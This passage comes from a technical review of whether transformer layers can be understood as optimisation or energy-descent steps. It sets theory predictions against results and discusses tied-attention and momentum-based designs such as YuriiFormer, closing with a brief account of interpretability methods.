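| Compression | The bits needed within subspaces fall through CRATE's layers | They usually fell, but not necessarily because of attention |
| Compression | Segmentation improves with depth in CRATE | It did |
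| Compression | Tokens in ordinary models become steadily more compact | In decoders, entropy fell sharply and then recovered |
| Energy | Attention draws tokens into clusters | This happened in ALBERT, but Llama tokens turned mainly towards one special token |
| Energy | Query-key products are symmetric, if all tokens share one energy | No model was exactly symmetric, and some decoders were no more symmetric than random matrices |
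| Gradient descent | In a one-layer linear model, doubling the inputs makes predictions four times too large | Theorists proved this for the trained layer |
| Gradient descent | Multiplying all the example answers multiplies the prediction equally | Deep softmax models broke this rule outside their training range |
| Gradient descent | The order of the examples doesn't matter | It mattered considerably in LLaMA-7B |

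We would learn more from a success in some of these tests than in others. Yu and colleagues expected segmentation to improve in deeper layers because each CRATE layer is supposed to refine the previous layer's result. But the ordinary ViT also improved slightly with depth, and many other theories would predict some improvement. The prediction about doubled inputs is much more informative, because it gives the exact size of an error that a user could otherwise discover only by testing the model.

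Theories about training have predicted the behaviour of full transformers more successfully. Examples are Saponati and colleagues' theory of symmetry and Wurgaft and colleagues' theory of memorisation. Neither depends on identifying the procedure that an attention layer carries out.

### Layers designed from the accounts

A theory can also be useful for designing models. Xu and colleagues trained language models with 86 to 162 million parameters and replaced standard attention with the weight-tied version that takes an exact downhill step on each token's energy. Tying the matrices halved the number of attention parameters but raised perplexity only slightly.

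Since one downhill step rarely reaches the bottom, they also let each layer take two steps. This consistently improved the models, and two-step attention sometimes beat standard attention despite having fewer parameters. Taking three or more steps did not consistently improve language models further. In a small test on smooth artificial functions, the average error of a tied MLP with 22,660 parameters fell from 0.0119 with one step to 0.0092 with two and 0.0086 with four, then rose slightly to 0.0088 with eight. A standard gated MLP with 33,940 parameters had an error of 0.0122. However, four steps took about three times as much computation as one.

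Applying a standard MLP twice brought little or no improvement, and applying standard attention twice sometimes made predictions worse. If a standard layer were a downhill step on an energy, we might expect a second step to help, as it did in the tied version. This is mild evidence against that idea, but it isn't conclusive, because Xu and colleagues held the layer's original inputs fixed between steps, while reapplying a standard layer changes them.

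YuriiFormer, by Zimin and colleagues, borrows momentum from optimisation, where each step continues partly in the direction of earlier steps, which often speeds up progress. YuriiFormer gives every token a second vector, its velocity, which accumulates the outputs of earlier layers. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, this lowered the loss of a 12-layer model from 2.990 to 2.920 and that of a 24-layer model from 2.758 to 2.702. The smaller model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, rose from 30.0% to 31.8%.

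Zimin and colleagues describe the models they compare as equal in size, but their count leaves out a separate table of starting velocities, which adds 38.6 million parameters to a model of 124 million. Gai, Huang and Wu controlled for this in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026), which tests related designs. On simple children's stories, their best momentum design had a loss of 1.127, compared with 1.158 for a standard transformer. Widening the standard transformer to the same number of parameters lowered its loss to 1.145, closing about 40% of the gap. The remaining gap was much larger than the variation between training runs, so momentum seems to help.

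They also tried other features of optimisation algorithms. The losses below are for 12-layer models on OpenWebText.

| Update from layer to layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3.008 |
| Rescaling each coordinate, as a preconditioner does | 3.015 |
| Simple momentum | 2.945 |
| Momentum with rescaling | 2.991 |
| YuriiFormer | 2.941 |
| Triple momentum, with one more learned setting | 2.934 |

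Simple momentum gave most of the improvement, while rescaling without momentum made the model slightly worse. This is surprising if layers are optimisation steps, because rescaling often helps optimisers a lot. Gai and colleagues explain that the normalisation in their designs already removes much of the effect of rescaling. They also find that momentum changes how small disturbances travel through the network. A velocity vector gives later layers another way to use the outputs of earlier ones, which could help whether or not the layers are optimising anything.

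The direction of the supposed optimisation makes no difference to the design either. Gai and colleagues treat attention as a step that decreases the interaction energy $\sum_{i,j}\exp(x_i\cdot x_j)$, although attention with identity matrices increases it. Because the learned matrices can reverse the sign, both interpretations lead to the same architecture, so we can't use its good performance to decide which is right. Zimin and colleagues themselves call optimisation algorithms "design analogies rather than literal solvers".

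More generally, a successful design isn't evidence about standard models. When tied layers perform nearly as well as untied ones, this shows that a network can do well under the constraint. But standard training doesn't impose that constraint, and the query and key matrices of trained decoders show little of the symmetry that joint energies require. An improved design mainly helps researchers build later designs. To find out whether standard models take energy steps, researchers have to measure standard models.

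### What interpretability teams use

Interpretability teams usually start with a trained model rather than a theory. They look for features or heads that matter and test them by intervention, as Yin and Steinhardt did with function-vector heads. Sparse autoencoders and automated descriptions of neurons don't depend on knowing what an attention layer optimises. A description may predict a neuron's activity poorly, and training autoencoders is slow; Bai and Ma needed about a day for a single layer of a GPT-2-sized model. But researchers can apply these methods to existing models, whereas CRATE requires training a new, less accurate one.
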